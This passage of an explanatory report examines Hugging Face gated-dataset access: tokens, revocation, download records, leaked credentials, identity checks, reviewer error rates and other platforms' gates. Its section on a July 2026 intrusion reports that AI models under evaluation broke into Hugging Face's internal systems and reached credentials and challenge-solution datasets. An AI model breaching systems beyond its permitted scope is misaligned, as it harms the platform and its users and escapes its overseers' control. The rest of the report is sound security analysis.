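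Writing the token into the code is risky because anyone who gets the script also gets the token. She could instead store it on her computer in a setting called `HF_TOKEN`, where Hugging Face's software looks for it. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* also describes a login command that gives her a short code to enter in her browser, then saves a token on her machine. That token expires after a while, but the software renews it as long as she keeps using it.

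When she runs the program, the download goes like this:

1. The program asks the hub for the file and attaches the token to its request.
2. The hub works out which account the token belongs to and what the token permits.
3. The hub checks that this account has access to the repository.
4. The hub issues a second, short-lived token for the storage system that holds the file.
5. The program uses the second token to fetch the file and saves it in a cache, a folder of downloaded files on the student's computer.

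The storage token works for only one repository and one version of its files, according to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*. The hub returns error 401 instead of a storage token if the student's own token is missing or invalid, and error 403 if her token is valid but does not give her access.

None of these steps uses her answers to the access form. The committee read them when it made its decision, and the hub now checks only the decision. If she told the committee she would test one model and now wants the questions for something else, the download works the same way.

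### Read and fine-grained tokens

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token.

| Type | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|
| Read | Read every repository the account can read, including private ones |
| Write | Read the same repositories and change those the account can edit |
| Fine-grained | Only what the owner selects, such as reading one named repository |

A read token can download gated files without extra settings. For a fine-grained token, the student can name the repository or tick a box that covers all gated repositories. The box is labelled "Read access to contents of all public gated repos you can access", according to a reply in the forum thread *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*. "Public" here refers only to the listing.

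Ticking the box only lets the token use approvals that the student's account already has, so someone with no approvals would gain no access by ticking it. Each download needs both an approved account and a token with the right permission.

An outside website can ask for the same permission when the student signs in with her Hugging Face account, by requesting the `gated-repos` scope. If she agrees, the website can read every gated repository she has access to, but not her private ones. The people who run the website don't need the committee's approval.

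### Why an approved user may be refused

Because the hub checks both the account and the token, an approved user can read a dataset in the browser while their script gets an error.

| Problem | Usual error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The token is missing, mistyped or no longer valid | 401 | Create a new token or log in again |
| A fine-grained token lacks the permission for gated repositories | 403 | Edit the token's permissions |
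| The program also needs a second gated repository | 403 | Request access to that one too |
| An organisation's rules block a member's token | 403 | Ask an administrator |
| The uploader has withdrawn the approval | 403 | Contact the uploader |

The error message from a failed download can be misleading. In the discussion *Got access, but can't download this dataset. Can you help?*, a user had access to a gated collection of speech recordings and could download it by hand, but that would have taken hundreds of clicks. The user's script failed with a message to visit the dataset's page and ask for access.

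In the thread *Unable to access model*, another approved user reported that a gated Google model had stopped loading after Hugging Face changed how it handles tokens. The user wondered whether each token now had its own list of gated models. Someone replied that access belongs to the account and a token only identifies that account, so any valid token should work. By then the user had lost about 168 hours on an A100, an expensive chip used for AI work, shortly before a deadline.

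Sometimes an approved user can't download a gated model solely because of a problem with their token. In *API Access Issue for Gated Model "darkbert-base-cased" Despite Approved Access*, an approved user suspected that permissions were out of sync between the website and the download system. But the hub had also rejected the token when the user asked which account it belonged to, a check that doesn't involve gating.

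People can miss the need for a second approval because one AI system may load several repositories. *Cannot access gated repo for pyannote/speaker-diarization-3.1* discusses a gated tool that works out who is speaking in a recording. The tool also requires a separate gated model that divides the recording into segments, and someone who has accepted only the tool's terms gets a 403 error for the model.

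People who use several accounts can also send the wrong token without noticing. According to a University of Virginia course guide, Hugging Face's software looks for a token first in the code, then in `HF_TOKEN`, and only then in the saved login. If `HF_TOKEN` still holds an old token from another account, logging in with the approved account will not help until the user removes it.

These failures inconvenience honest users and do little for security. They also give people a reason to choose a broad read token over a narrow one. The reply about which boxes to tick recommends the broad token to anyone who is unsure, because a read token "usually gets the job done". In July 2026 Hugging Face added ready-made sets of permissions (Hugging Face, *Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026), which should make a narrow token easier to set up.

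### One approved person, many users

The student's lab now wants to repeat the test whenever it trains a new version of its model. She stores her token on the lab's server, and a scheduled job downloads the questions every night. A colleague may have written the job, five others may read the results, and the student may be on holiday. The hub still sends the file because every request carries her token and her account is approved.

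Evaluation software commonly works this way. NVIDIA's *Authentication*, a troubleshooting page for the company's evaluation tools, lists gated datasets that require both approved access and a token in `HF_TOKEN`. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The software uses whatever token is on the machine, so access does not depend on who started the run.

Hugging Face recommends a similar arrangement for companies, in which one member of an organisation requests access to a gated model and then creates a fine-grained token for a production system. It says such tokens "can be shared among your organization without impacting your account". This helps protect the member's other files, but it doesn't address whether the uploader agreed to give the rest of the organisation access. Under the University of Virginia guide, students should never share tokens, and each person should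 have their own. For the pathogen questions, the student's laboratory should follow the university's rule, because the committee approved her and not her colleagues.

The laboratory cannot easily replace her token with one of its own. Hugging Face lets organisations on its Enterprise plan issue temporary tokens for their members, but these do not work on other organisations' repositories. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes service account tokens as covering the organisation's own resources, so they have a similar limit. A laboratory that uses someone else's gated dataset therefore relies on one person's account.

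Automated jobs no longer need a stored token. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), jobs on services that build and test software can read any gated repository their user has access to. The job proves its identity to the hub and receives a temporary token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, this token expires after one hour, whereas a personal token lasts until someone revokes it. That makes a leaked token much less dangerous. But the job still acts for one approved user, and the uploader learns nothing about who else can run it.

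AI agents can also get a token. When an agent runs Hugging Face's login command, the command prints instructions for the agent to pass on to its user, who has 15 minutes to enter a code in a browser. The user therefore has to approve the login once, but not each time the agent uses the token.

The university group could address some of this by requiring in its terms that everyone who uses the questions have their own approval, and by adding a form field that asks where the applicant will keep the files. If an applicant names a server shared by forty people, the committee can ask about it. But the answer is self-reported, and the hub does not stop the student from copying the file to a different server the next day.

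### What revocation stops

If the committee changes its mind, the group can reject the student's account on Hugging Face, and her next download will fail whichever token she uses. Several other people can also cut off access, with different effects.

| Who acts | What they do | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader | Rejects the account | That account's downloads of this dataset | Copies already downloaded |
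| The token's owner | Deletes or replaces the token | Every use of that token | The account's other tokens, and existing copies |
| Anyone who finds a leaked token | Reports it to Hugging Face | Every use of that token | The account's other tokens, and existing copies |
| An organisation's administrator | Revokes a member's token | That token's use on the organisation's repositories | The token elsewhere, and existing copies |

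Replacing a token does not affect the account's approval. If the laboratory deletes the student's token after a leak, she can create another and continue downloading. This is convenient if a stranger stole the token, but if the committee no longer trusts the student, the group has to reject her account.

None of these actions deletes a file from anyone's computer. Hugging Face's software normally keeps downloads in a cache and reuses them, and it has an offline mode that reads only from the cache. If the laboratory's server runs in this mode, the nightly test continues after the committee has rejected the student, because the program never contacts the hub. A copy on a memory stick also remains usable, and a file of fifty questions is small enough to email.

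Some evaluation software openly supports reusing a copy. The instructions for *CyberGym* in Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, tell users who already have the data to link to their existing folder. Otherwise the program downloads it from Hugging Face. The full dataset is 236 gigabytes, so a team has good reason to download it once and share it.

Shared copies are also normal on university computing clusters. *Using HuggingFace Datasets*, a guide for users of the UMass Unity cluster, shows how to load Meta's Llama 3 models from a shared directory. The example code contains no token because it reads the files from the cluster's own disk. The university may have its own rules about who can use them, but Hugging Face doesn't enforce those rules. If Meta withdrew access from the person who downloaded the files, users of the directory could still read them.

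Deleting the original also leaves copies in other people's datasets. Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security found a working access key for Amazon's cloud service that someone had pasted into a chatbot. The key had ended up in a published collection of chatbot conversations and was then copied about 18 times in other uploads. If an approved user posted a pathogen question publicly, it could spread in the same way.

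The group can still ask people to delete their copies, and its terms can require this. Most honest users would probably comply, so a recall is worth trying if the group finds that a question is more dangerous than it thought. But the group could not verify the deletions, and a user who had already broken other terms would have little reason to comply.

### What the hub records

Hugging Face produces several records relevant to a suspected leak, but none gives the uploader a list of who downloaded the files and when.

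| Record | Who can use it | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counter | Anyone | An approximate number of downloads | Who downloaded the files |
| Publisher Analytics | Organisations on a paid plan | Daily downloads of each of their datasets | Who downloaded the files |
| Request logs | Organisations that buy an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan | The time, country, program and scrambled user ID for each request | Names and usernames |
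| Audit Logs | Organisations on a paid plan | Members' actions, such as changing a gate's settings | Downloads |
| Download Analytics | Organisations, about their own members | How much data each member downloaded | Which datasets the data came from |

The download counter is a poor guide to how many people have the data. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the hub counts everything downloaded from one internet address within five minutes as a single download. If twelve people have access to the pathogen questions, one nightly job on ten machines with separate addresses could still raise the counter by 300 in a month. Twelve people in one office who downloaded the file within five minutes might add only one.

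The paid request logs are more useful. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, each line includes a code that stands for the user's ID, and nobody can turn the code back into the ID. The group could see that all 300 downloads came from one account, or that an account had downloaded the file in four countries on the same day, which would suggest a shared or stolen token. It could not look the account up in its list of approved users, but it might guess whose account it was if the first download under that code came three minutes after it approved somebody.

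Hugging Face's records for administrators would not show that the student had downloaded the pathogen questions. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* lists every event that an organisation can review, and downloads are not among them. Its *Download Analytics* covers usage by the downloader's organisation. The student's university could see only how much data she had downloaded, and Hugging Face keeps those figures for 90 days.

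Hugging Face must know more than it shows to uploaders, because it has to connect each request to an account to enforce the gate, and it produces the scrambled user IDs from real ones. An uploader investigating a leak would therefore have to ask the company for help. Even the company's records end with the download, so they cannot show who opened the file afterwards, whether they passed it on, or whether a developer trained a model on it.

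### Exposed credentials

A stolen token lets a stranger download whatever its owner can. The hub's usual check passes because the owner's account is approved, so the theft may go unnoticed unless someone spots unusual activity.

People often expose credentials. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and tokens, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face. Ayrey (2026) reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* that the company found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets after searching 187 million files. The post is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions news from July, so the company must have edited it later.

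Most of these credentials, including thousands of database logins and keys for cloud services, have nothing to do with gated datasets. Ayrey separately counts 237 Hugging Face tokens that could change repositories and 70 that had administrator rights over an organisation. The two groups may overlap, so together they contain between 237 and 307 tokens, or roughly 0.1% of everything found.

Those figures come from a chart of tokens that can make changes, because Ayrey was concerned about attackers altering software that other people install. The chart leaves out read tokens, which are just as dangerous for a gated dataset, and does not show how many of the owners had access to anything gated. The scan supports the general point that working tokens end up in public, but the university group cannot use it to estimate how likely its own approved users are to leak one.

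This count comes from a security vendor, which benefits when readers worry about leaks. The company says it checked that the credentials worked. It also shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication, and Hugging Face already uses Truffle Security's scanner to look for leaked credentials on its site. That makes the count more credible than a bare marketing claim, though Hugging Face is a partner, not an independent reviewer.

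Tokens can also leak from the hub. In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of its site where people run AI applications (Dataconomy, 2024). The company suspected that someone had obtained credentials stored there. It revoked the affected tokens and advised users to switch to fine-grained ones.

Fine-grained tokens help the student more than they help the university group. If she stores a broad read token on the laboratory's server and a thief takes it, the thief can download her private work as well as the pathogen questions. A token limited to the one repository would protect her private work, but the thief could still download the questions. The group needs stolen tokens to stop working quickly, so the one-hour tokens for automated jobs are a real improvement. Other stolen tokens keep working until somebody notices the leak and revokes them.

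Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can report it to the company, which immediately cancels it and emails the owner. Software that scans for leaked credentials can report many tokens at once.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reached its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and advised users to replace their tokens. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the breach was carried out by its own models, which it had been testing on the ExploitGym evaluation. Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, says the only customer assets accessed were the ExploitGym and CyberGym challenge solutions "stored in five datasets".

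Gated access depends on the security of the platform that enforces it. Even if the committee vets every applicant and requires short-lived tokens, someone who gains control of the systems that store the pathogen questions can still get them. If the university group cannot accept that risk, it should keep the questions off the hub.

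## What a Hugging Face gate verifies about identity and purpose

The doctoral student who requested access to the fifty pathogen questions made seven claims. By sending the request, she claimed that the account and its email address were hers. On the form, she gave her name, university, country and reason for wanting the questions, and promised not to repost them. Some of these claims have much more evidence behind them than others.

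| Claim | Evidence the hub or uploader has | What it proves | What would prove more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account is hers | A successful login | Somebody could log in to it | A second login step, such as a code from her phone |
| The email address is hers | A confirmed address | Somebody could read the mailbox on the day they confirmed it | A reply to a message sent now |
| Legal name | A name on the profile and the form | Somebody typed it | An identity document compared with her face |
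| Employer | A typed answer, and perhaps a work email address | At most, that the employer gave somebody a mailbox | Confirmation from the employer |
| Country | A choice from a menu, and her IP address if the uploader blocks EU users | At most, where her connection appeared to be | Proof of residence, citizenship or employment, depending on the rule |
| Purpose | A typed or chosen answer | She gave that answer | Project documents and a supervisor's confirmation |
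| Promised conduct | A ticked box | The account accepted the terms | What she does later |

### The account and the email address

To open an account, a user must accept Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) and provide an email address, a password, a username and a full name. Individuals must be at least 13, so having an account does not show that someone is an adult. The information must be "accurate and valid", and users are responsible for anything done with their accounts. The September 2022 terms are still current. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, recorded no change between its first capture in May and its latest on 21 October 2026.

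These rules bind users, but the terms do not describe any check that users follow them. If the student left her laptop open in a shared office, a colleague could apply in her name. A second login step would make it harder for a stranger to use her account from elsewhere. Organisations on a paid plan can require this step for their members, but the gate has no setting to require it for outside applicants.

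Hugging Face also asks users to confirm their email addresses. Its guidance on gated datasets does not say whether they must do so before requesting access. Even a confirmed address may be out of date, because the user could have confirmed it years before applying.

When someone requests a protected dataset on EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, the platform emails them an agreement with a link, according to EBRAINS's *Human Data Gateway*. Clicking the link accepts the agreement and proves again that the user can read email sent to their address. An uploader on Hugging Face can get much the same assurance by emailing each applicant a question and waiting for the reply.

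### The name and the country

A match between the name on the applicant's profile and the name on the form does not verify identity, because the applicant typed both. If the reviewer then finds a microbiologist of that name on the university's website, this shows that she exists, but not that she sent the request. To confirm that she sent it, the reviewer needs her to do something that other people could not easily do, such as answer an email sent to the address on her university page.

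It would usually be easier to rely on an institution that has already checked an applicant's identity than to ask for her passport. A passport would be better evidence of her legal name, but the access form does not accept attachments, and the group sharing the dataset would have to collect and protect copies of strangers' passports.

The country is harder to check because the question is vague. A Brazilian citizen who lives in Spain and works remotely for a Canadian university could honestly choose any of the three countries. The group should first decide whether it needs the country of citizenship, residence or employment, since a residence permit doesn't show who employs her.

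The hub's own location check applies only to the EU restriction, and the access report does not include its result. Hugging Face's terms also make users responsible for complying with US sanctions and export controls, so having an account is not evidence that someone has passed a sanctions check.

### What a university email address shows

Suppose the student's account has an address at her university's domain, and the reviewer has confirmed on the university's website that the domain is genuine. The reviewer knows that the university gave somebody a mailbox, and that whoever confirmed the address could read it at the time. This is much better evidence than a typed answer. The university had a reason to issue the address and can probably identify its holder, so the group could complain to the university if the questions leaked.

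A university email address does not show the holder's job. The holder could be a first-year student, a librarian, a visiting scholar or a retired professor. The holder may also have left the university, since some let graduates keep their addresses. Others at the university may not know about the project, and someone who has taken over the mailbox could answer messages sent to it.

The lack of a university address is even weaker evidence. Independent researchers and people between jobs may not have one, and other applicants have one but joined the hub with a personal address. An account can hold several addresses, so the uploader may see a personal one even if the applicant has also confirmed a university one. A reviewer who rejects every personal address will therefore turn away some people who could have proved where they work if asked.

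In a student offer for its open models, OpenAI asked applicants for their full name, an email address from an accredited academic institution, their Hugging Face username and their planned use. OpenAI limited the offer to the first 500 people who qualified and reserved the right to verify their eligibility before awarding anything. The university group could likewise use email addresses as a first filter before a closer check.

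### Verified organisations

An applicant may also belong to an organisation on Hugging Face, which is a shared workspace for several accounts. An organisation's name is weak evidence by itself. Whoever creates an organisation declares that they have authority to act for it, and the terms do not mention proof. A security researcher once registered an unverified organisation under a company's name, and employees of that company joined it, believing it was official.

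A verified badge is better evidence. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* links the badge to an email domain that the organisation has verified. Whoever sets the domain must have a matching email address, according to a setting quoted in *Access control for organization with verified name*. Hugging Face also reviews these requests. When KhalidF's new organisation was stuck on "pending", KhalidF was told in *Organization email domain pending verification* that the badge would appear soon "if everything looks good", but not what the reviewers look for.

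Even a genuine badge applies to the organisation, not its members. Once an organisation has set its domain, anyone with a verified email address at that domain can join with one click, although organisations on a paid plan can require an administrator to approve them first. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* also lists invitation links and individual additions as ways to join, so some members of a verified organisation may have no address at its domain.

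Little of this helps the group's reviewer. The access report does not list an applicant's organisations, so the reviewer would have to check the applicant's profile. An organisation can also hide its list of members. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* explains that an organisation on a paid plan that has verified its domain can see its members' email addresses at that domain. An uploader at another institution cannot see those addresses this way.

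Hugging Face runs stronger checks for some paying customers. Before a company can require everyone on its network to log in, Hugging Face's engineers and the company's administrators manually verify which IP addresses belong to the company. This protects the company's network but gives dataset uploaders no information about the people requesting access.

### Identity assurance levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scale for how firmly an organisation has linked an account to a real person. The current version is part of Special Publication 800-63-4. It is written mainly for federal agencies, but other organisations can use it voluntarily. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, divide identity proofing into three steps. For the doctoral student, they would work like this:

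1. **Resolution:** The checker collects enough information to distinguish her from everyone else, including other people with her name.
2. **Validation:** The checker confirms that her documents are genuine and that the details on them are accurate.
3. **Verification:** The checker confirms that she is the person to whom the documents belong.

The guidelines grade documents as fair (for example, a student or company identity card), strong (a driving licence) or superior (a US passport). They also define three identity assurance levels (IALs), and a category below them for accounts with no identity proofing.

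| Level | Evidence required | How the checker links the person to it | What it is designed to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | No check | Not applicable |
| IAL1 | One fair, strong or superior item | For example, a code sent to a validated address | Automated mass sign-ups and invented identities |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | Stricter checks on every item | Stolen documents and simple forgeries |
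| IAL3 | The same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | A trained agent attends a session at a controlled site | Advanced forgery and impersonation |

An ordinary Hugging Face account falls into NIST's category with no identity proofing. Confirming an email address does not change this, because NIST allows services in this category to check some details for other reasons. One method for Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1) similarly has the applicant return a code, but that code goes to an address that the checker has already validated and connected to the applicant's evidence. Hugging Face sends its message to an address that the user supplied.

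A university email address or student card would not be enough to raise the student's account to IAL1 either. At IAL1 and above, the checker must collect a government identifier, such as a passport number, and validate it against a reliable source.

Older descriptions of the scale can be confusing because the definition of IAL1 has changed. Imprivata, which sells identity software, says IAL1 does not require verifying who the applicant is. This matches the previous edition, which placed accounts with self-declared details at IAL1. An uploader who says a gate "meets IAL1" should therefore say which edition they mean.

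The guidelines also let someone else, called an applicant reference, vouch for people who lack the usual documents, but the checker must first verify the reference's identity to at least the same level. The university group could likewise verify supervisors' identities when it contacts them. The reviewer should find the supervisor's email address independently, because a reply from an address the student supplied may come from the student herself.

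### Purpose and promised conduct

Even identity proofing at IAL3 would not establish why the student wants the pathogen questions. Temoshok and colleagues state that their guidelines do not cover deciding whether someone is suitable for a service. A person who plans to misuse the data can hold a genuine passport, and someone using a pseudonym may only want to check the questions for mistakes.

Proof of an applicant's identity still helps indirectly, because the group reviewing her request can read her earlier papers, ask her university about her and hold her responsible if she breaks the terms. It could do none of this with only a username. But someone who intends to cause harm for the first time will also have a clean record.

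To check her purpose, the group has to compare it with something outside the form. It could ask for the project's research plan to find out which model she will test, why she needs these particular questions and where she will store them. A plan shows that the request makes sense, but it is weaker evidence if she wrote it for the application, because a language model can produce a plausible one in seconds. A grant award or an ethics committee's decision is better evidence, because other people had to approve the project and can confirm that they did.

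A supervisor can confirm that the project exists and that the student is working on it. A second person then knows she has the questions, which may make her more careful with them. But the supervisor may know little about how she handles files, and has some interest in the project going ahead.

Organisers of research competitions often give participants data for a set task. In the forum thread *dataset download problem*, junqiangchen could not download a competition's data from Hugging Face. Someone replied that participants had to request permission on Hugging Face before the organisers could accept their separate data request. Organisers can compare an applicant's stated purpose with the task and later check whether the applicant submitted an entry. An entry would show that the applicant used the data as intended, but not that they did nothing else with it.

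The group can judge whether the student kept her promise not to repost the questions only by what happens afterwards. If the questions appear online, somebody broke the terms, though the group may not know who. If they don't appear, she may still have shared the file privately. The group could ask for a short report after six months, with her results and where any remaining copies are. People who never reply would at least be easy to identify and could lose their access.

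### How much a reviewer can achieve

As a hypothetical example, suppose the group receives 1,005 requests for the pathogen questions, five of them from people who intend to misuse them. If the reviewer refuses 40% of the ill-intentioned applicants and mistakenly refuses 10% of the honest ones, the reviewer will approve three ill-intentioned applicants and refuse 100 honest ones.

| | Ill-intentioned | Honest | Total |
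|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Refused | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Admitted | 3 | 900 | 903 |

The review reduces the share of ill-intentioned people from 0.50% of applicants to 0.33% of those admitted. The reviewer turns away 100 researchers and two ill-intentioned people, so about 98% of the refusals are mistakes. At the earlier estimate of fifteen minutes per request, reviewing the requests would also take about 250 hours.

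The reviewer is four times as likely to refuse an ill-intentioned applicant as an honest one, but the results are still poor because honest applicants are so much more common. Even a small error rate among 1,000 people produces far more mistaken refusals than there are dangerous applicants.

If the reviewer refuses 80% of the ill-intentioned applicants and everything else stays the same, only one of them gets in, and the ill-intentioned share of those admitted falls to 0.11%. The group still turns away 100 researchers. If the reviewer instead keeps the original refusal rate for ill-intentioned applicants but reduces mistaken refusals from 10% to 1%, the group turns away only ten researchers, but three ill-intentioned people still get in and make up 0.30% of those admitted.

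The detection rate therefore determines how many dangerous people get the questions, while the rate of mistaken refusals mostly determines the cost to researchers. A short formula combines the two. If *d* is the fraction of ill-intentioned applicants refused and *f* is the fraction of honest applicants refused, then:

odds after review = odds before review × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The odds here are the number of ill-intentioned people for each honest one. In the original example they start at 5 to 1,000, and the review multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds. The multiplier would be the same with fifty ill-intentioned applicants instead of five. If a reviewer refused people at random, *d* and *f* would be equal and the odds would not change.

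For the pathogen questions, though, whether anyone dangerous gets in matters more than the share of users who are ill-intentioned. If each of the five ill-intentioned users has an independent 40% chance of being refused, the reviewer has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of stopping all of them. If each has an 80% chance of being refused, that rises to 33%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all five, the reviewer would need to catch each one about 99% of the time, which is very unlikely with only a few typed answers and an email address to go on.

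The calculation also assumes that each request comes from a different person. A rejection on Hugging Face applies to an account, and the hub does not establish who owns it, so the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the group has already refused the person behind a new request. NIST's resolution step addresses this by tying each applicant to one real person.

The group can reduce the harm to honest applicants by asking for more evidence before it refuses anyone. If 80 of the 100 researchers could satisfy the group with a supervisor's confirmation, only 20 would lose access. Asking for confirmation would help security only if ill-intentioned applicants found it harder to get than honest applicants did.

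### Deterrence and false assurance

The strongest benefit that defenders of weak checks can cite is that requiring a login excludes ordinary crawlers, which follows directly from how the gate works.

The second benefit is the access report, which always provides a record, though its usefulness depends on the user. If an honest researcher accidentally publishes the questions, the group can write to her within minutes, but someone who planned to misuse them may have given a name and address that can't be traced.

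The third benefit is deterrence, which is the hardest to measure. A curious person might give up when asked for a name and employer, and someone with bad intentions might worry about leaving a record. In the example, the reviewer stopped two of the five dangerous applicants. If the form discouraged two of them from applying, it would keep out as many without anyone reading a request. The form could also discourage honest people, particularly those who dislike giving personal details to strangers.

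Hugging Face's guidance on gated datasets gives no figures for how many people abandon the form. Uploaders cannot tell from the access report either, because it lists only people who applied. Even a count of abandoned forms would not show why people left. Randomly assigning visitors to different forms and comparing how many finished would be a better test, but it still could not show which visitors were dangerous.

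According to the false-assurance argument, a weak gate can make authors less careful, so they may publish more dangerous material than they would without it. Suppose the university group would publish all fifty of its pathogen questions behind a gate but only twenty without one. Three ill-intentioned people might get all fifty with the gate, whereas five might get the twenty without it. Whether the gate reduces the risk depends on how dangerous the other thirty questions are, and they could easily be the worst ones.

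Readers and reviewers can make a similar mistake. A reader may take "gated" to mean somebody vetted the users, and a reviewer may see a university address and stop asking about the project. The employees who joined the false company organisation show that people on the hub sometimes trust a name nobody has checked. But this is a single case that did not involve an access form, so it cannot show how often gates mislead people.

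On balance, weak checks are enough for the group's 550 harmless questions. For the 50 pathogen questions, the group should assume that a determined applicant can get through an ordinary gate. It should publish them on the hub only if it would accept that outcome or can properly check each applicant's identity and purpose before granting access.

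## Identity and purpose checks on other data platforms

Other data platforms control access much as Hugging Face does, with a public listing, a request and a decision. They differ mostly in who decides and what evidence that person sees. On some platforms, the uploader decides based on a few typed answers from the applicant. On others, staff write to the applicant's supervisor, confirm a training record or review the whole research project.

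### Kaggle and ModelScope

The platforms most similar to Hugging Face are Kaggle (Google's data-science competition site) and ModelScope (a hub for models and datasets that Alibaba started). Kaggle has traditionally made competitors accept a competition's rules before downloading its data, and some models there have required consent to the developer's licence. It has also asked for phone or identity verification in some cases. ModelScope has relied on registered accounts and, for some repositories, access applications. Both sites may have changed these rules.

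A phone check is slightly more useful than a confirmed email address because a new phone number is usually harder to get than a new email address. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, which helps on a platform where a rejection applies only to an account. But the platform can't learn the holder's employer or purpose from a phone number.

### Zenodo

Zenodo is a general research repository run by CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. An uploader can publish a dataset's description while restricting its files, and can choose to let visitors request access. Both account holders and guests can apply, according to Zenodo's *Access requests*. Zenodo can therefore require less of an applicant than Hugging Face, which always requires an account.

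The applicant fills in a form on the dataset's page, and the uploader accepts or declines. InvenioRDM's *Published record*, part of the documentation for the software behind Zenodo, describes two useful additions: the uploader and the applicant can exchange comments about a request, and the uploader can set an expiry date for access, which limits how long a forgotten approval lasts. Comments would have helped the Stanford lab that had no way to tell rejected applicants on Hugging Face what was wrong with their forms.

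Some of Zenodo's other sharing options can weaken gated access if the uploader is careless. According to *About collaboration and sharing*, an uploader can create a secret link that works for people with no Zenodo account. A colleague who receives the link can forward it to others. *Why does my restricted record show views and downloads?* adds that members of any community the dataset belongs to can open its restricted files. A community is a shared collection with its own members, so an uploader who adds a dataset to one just to make it easier to find also gives those members access to the files.

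Zenodo's staff do not decide access requests or overrule the uploader. Applicants who get no answer can try the uploader directly, but according to *Can I gain access to a restricted record's files?*, Zenodo will not share their contact details. An abandoned dataset on Zenodo is therefore as hard to obtain as one on Hugging Face.

### The VeriDark request form

VeriDark, a collection of text about and from the dark web, has a detailed request form on Zenodo. Manolache, Brad and colleagues (*VeriDark*, 2022) built it to test authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They took posts from the forums of two defunct illicit markets, Silk Road and Agora, and from a defunct Reddit forum about such markets. The Silk Road part alone has more than 600,000 pairs of posts for training.

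The researchers, from the security company Bitdefender and the University of Bucharest, wanted to help police investigate crime on the dark web. They recognised that the same methods could help unmask a whistleblower, a journalist or an undercover officer. They replaced the usernames with numbered placeholders, removed encryption keys and signatures, and restricted access to the files.

The form, which appears on the page for the *VeriDark SilkRoad1 Authorship Verification Dataset* (2022), asks for three things:

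1. The applicant's name, affiliation, job title and email address. It strongly recommends an institutional address for anyone who has one.
2. The intended use of the data.
3. An acknowledgement that the applicant will use the data only ethically.

The form then lists seven kinds of unethical use, including training language models on the posts, helping criminals evade the police and exposing the identity of reporters or whistleblowers. A reviewer can compare the applicant's stated purpose with this list. An applicant who wants to train a chatbot on the posts is plainly ineligible, but the reviewer learns very little from one who wants to "study writing style", because that description fits both police research and an attempt to unmask a whistleblower.

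Neither the form nor the paper describes any check on these answers. Manolache and colleagues say they grant access only to applicants who provide all three items, and that any member of the project can grant it. The paper lists six people who maintain the data, so VeriDark is less likely than most datasets to become unavailable if one person changes jobs. However, one member may approve an application that another would have questioned.

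The dataset's licence also weakens the access gate. VeriDark has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets people share the material if they credit its creators. On the request form, the team says only that it does "not encourage" passing on the dataset without its consent. Someone who reposted the files with credit could reasonably argue that the licence allowed it. The university group should make sure the licence on its pathogen questions forbids everything its access form forbids.

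VeriDark's gate has less to protect because the original forum posts were already public. It mainly keeps people from getting a large, cleaned collection with almost no effort. The team also withheld its processing software, which would have made it easy to recreate the dataset with the sensitive details left in. The university group wrote its own pathogen questions, which had never been public, so its gate matters more.

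### Harvard Dataverse

Dataverse is free software that universities and other institutions, including Harvard, use to run data repositories. Dataverse's *Dataset + File Management* explains that authors can restrict individual files. The university group could therefore put all 600 questions in one dataset and restrict only the file containing the fifty about pathogens. On Hugging Face it would need two repositories.

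If the authors allow requests, a visitor can ask for access to a restricted file, and the authors grant or reject the request. They can also add a guestbook, a short form about who is using the data and why. A reply in the forum thread *Questions about Guestbook Data Access and Notification Emails in Dataverse* describes two modes. In one, people who already have access fill in the guestbook when they download a file, and the dataset's contact gets no email. In the other, people fill it in when they request access, and the contact gets an email about the request. Only the second mode gives the authors the answers before they decide whether to grant access.

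Dataverse also allows access by group, such as everyone who logs in with a particular university's credentials. Such a login is better evidence of affiliation than a university email address on a Hugging Face account, because the university's own system confirms it each time. But the group would admit everyone with a working login, whatever they wanted the data for. A group can also be defined by IP addresses, such as those of a library's computers, but this establishes only where the user is connecting from.

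An experimental feature lets authors publish approximate statistics about a restricted table, with enough random noise added to protect the individuals in it. Researchers can use these statistics to judge whether the full data would be useful before requesting it. Test developers could similarly publish the number of questions on each topic, which might save them from reviewing requests by people who needed a different test.

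Harvard Dataverse, like Hugging Face, leaves access decisions to the people who share the data. Its *Element 5* says authors manage access to each dataset or file. Staff usually look at new submissions within a working day, but the repository's *Harvard Affiliates* says they do so only to catch spam.

Harvard compensates by limiting what authors can put behind the gate. It accepts sensitive data only if it has been anonymised and falls within levels 1 and 2 of the university's risk classification. It also recommends a data use agreement, a contract about what recipients may do with the data. In its sample wording for research plans, Harvard suggests keeping more sensitive data out of the repository and sharing it under a formal agreement between institutions.

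### PhysioNet

PhysioNet, managed by the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology, hosts medical research data. Most of it is open to anyone. For some datasets, including a collection of hospital records called MIMIC, PhysioNet's own staff check applicants. Suppose the doctoral student wants MIMIC for another project. She would have to:

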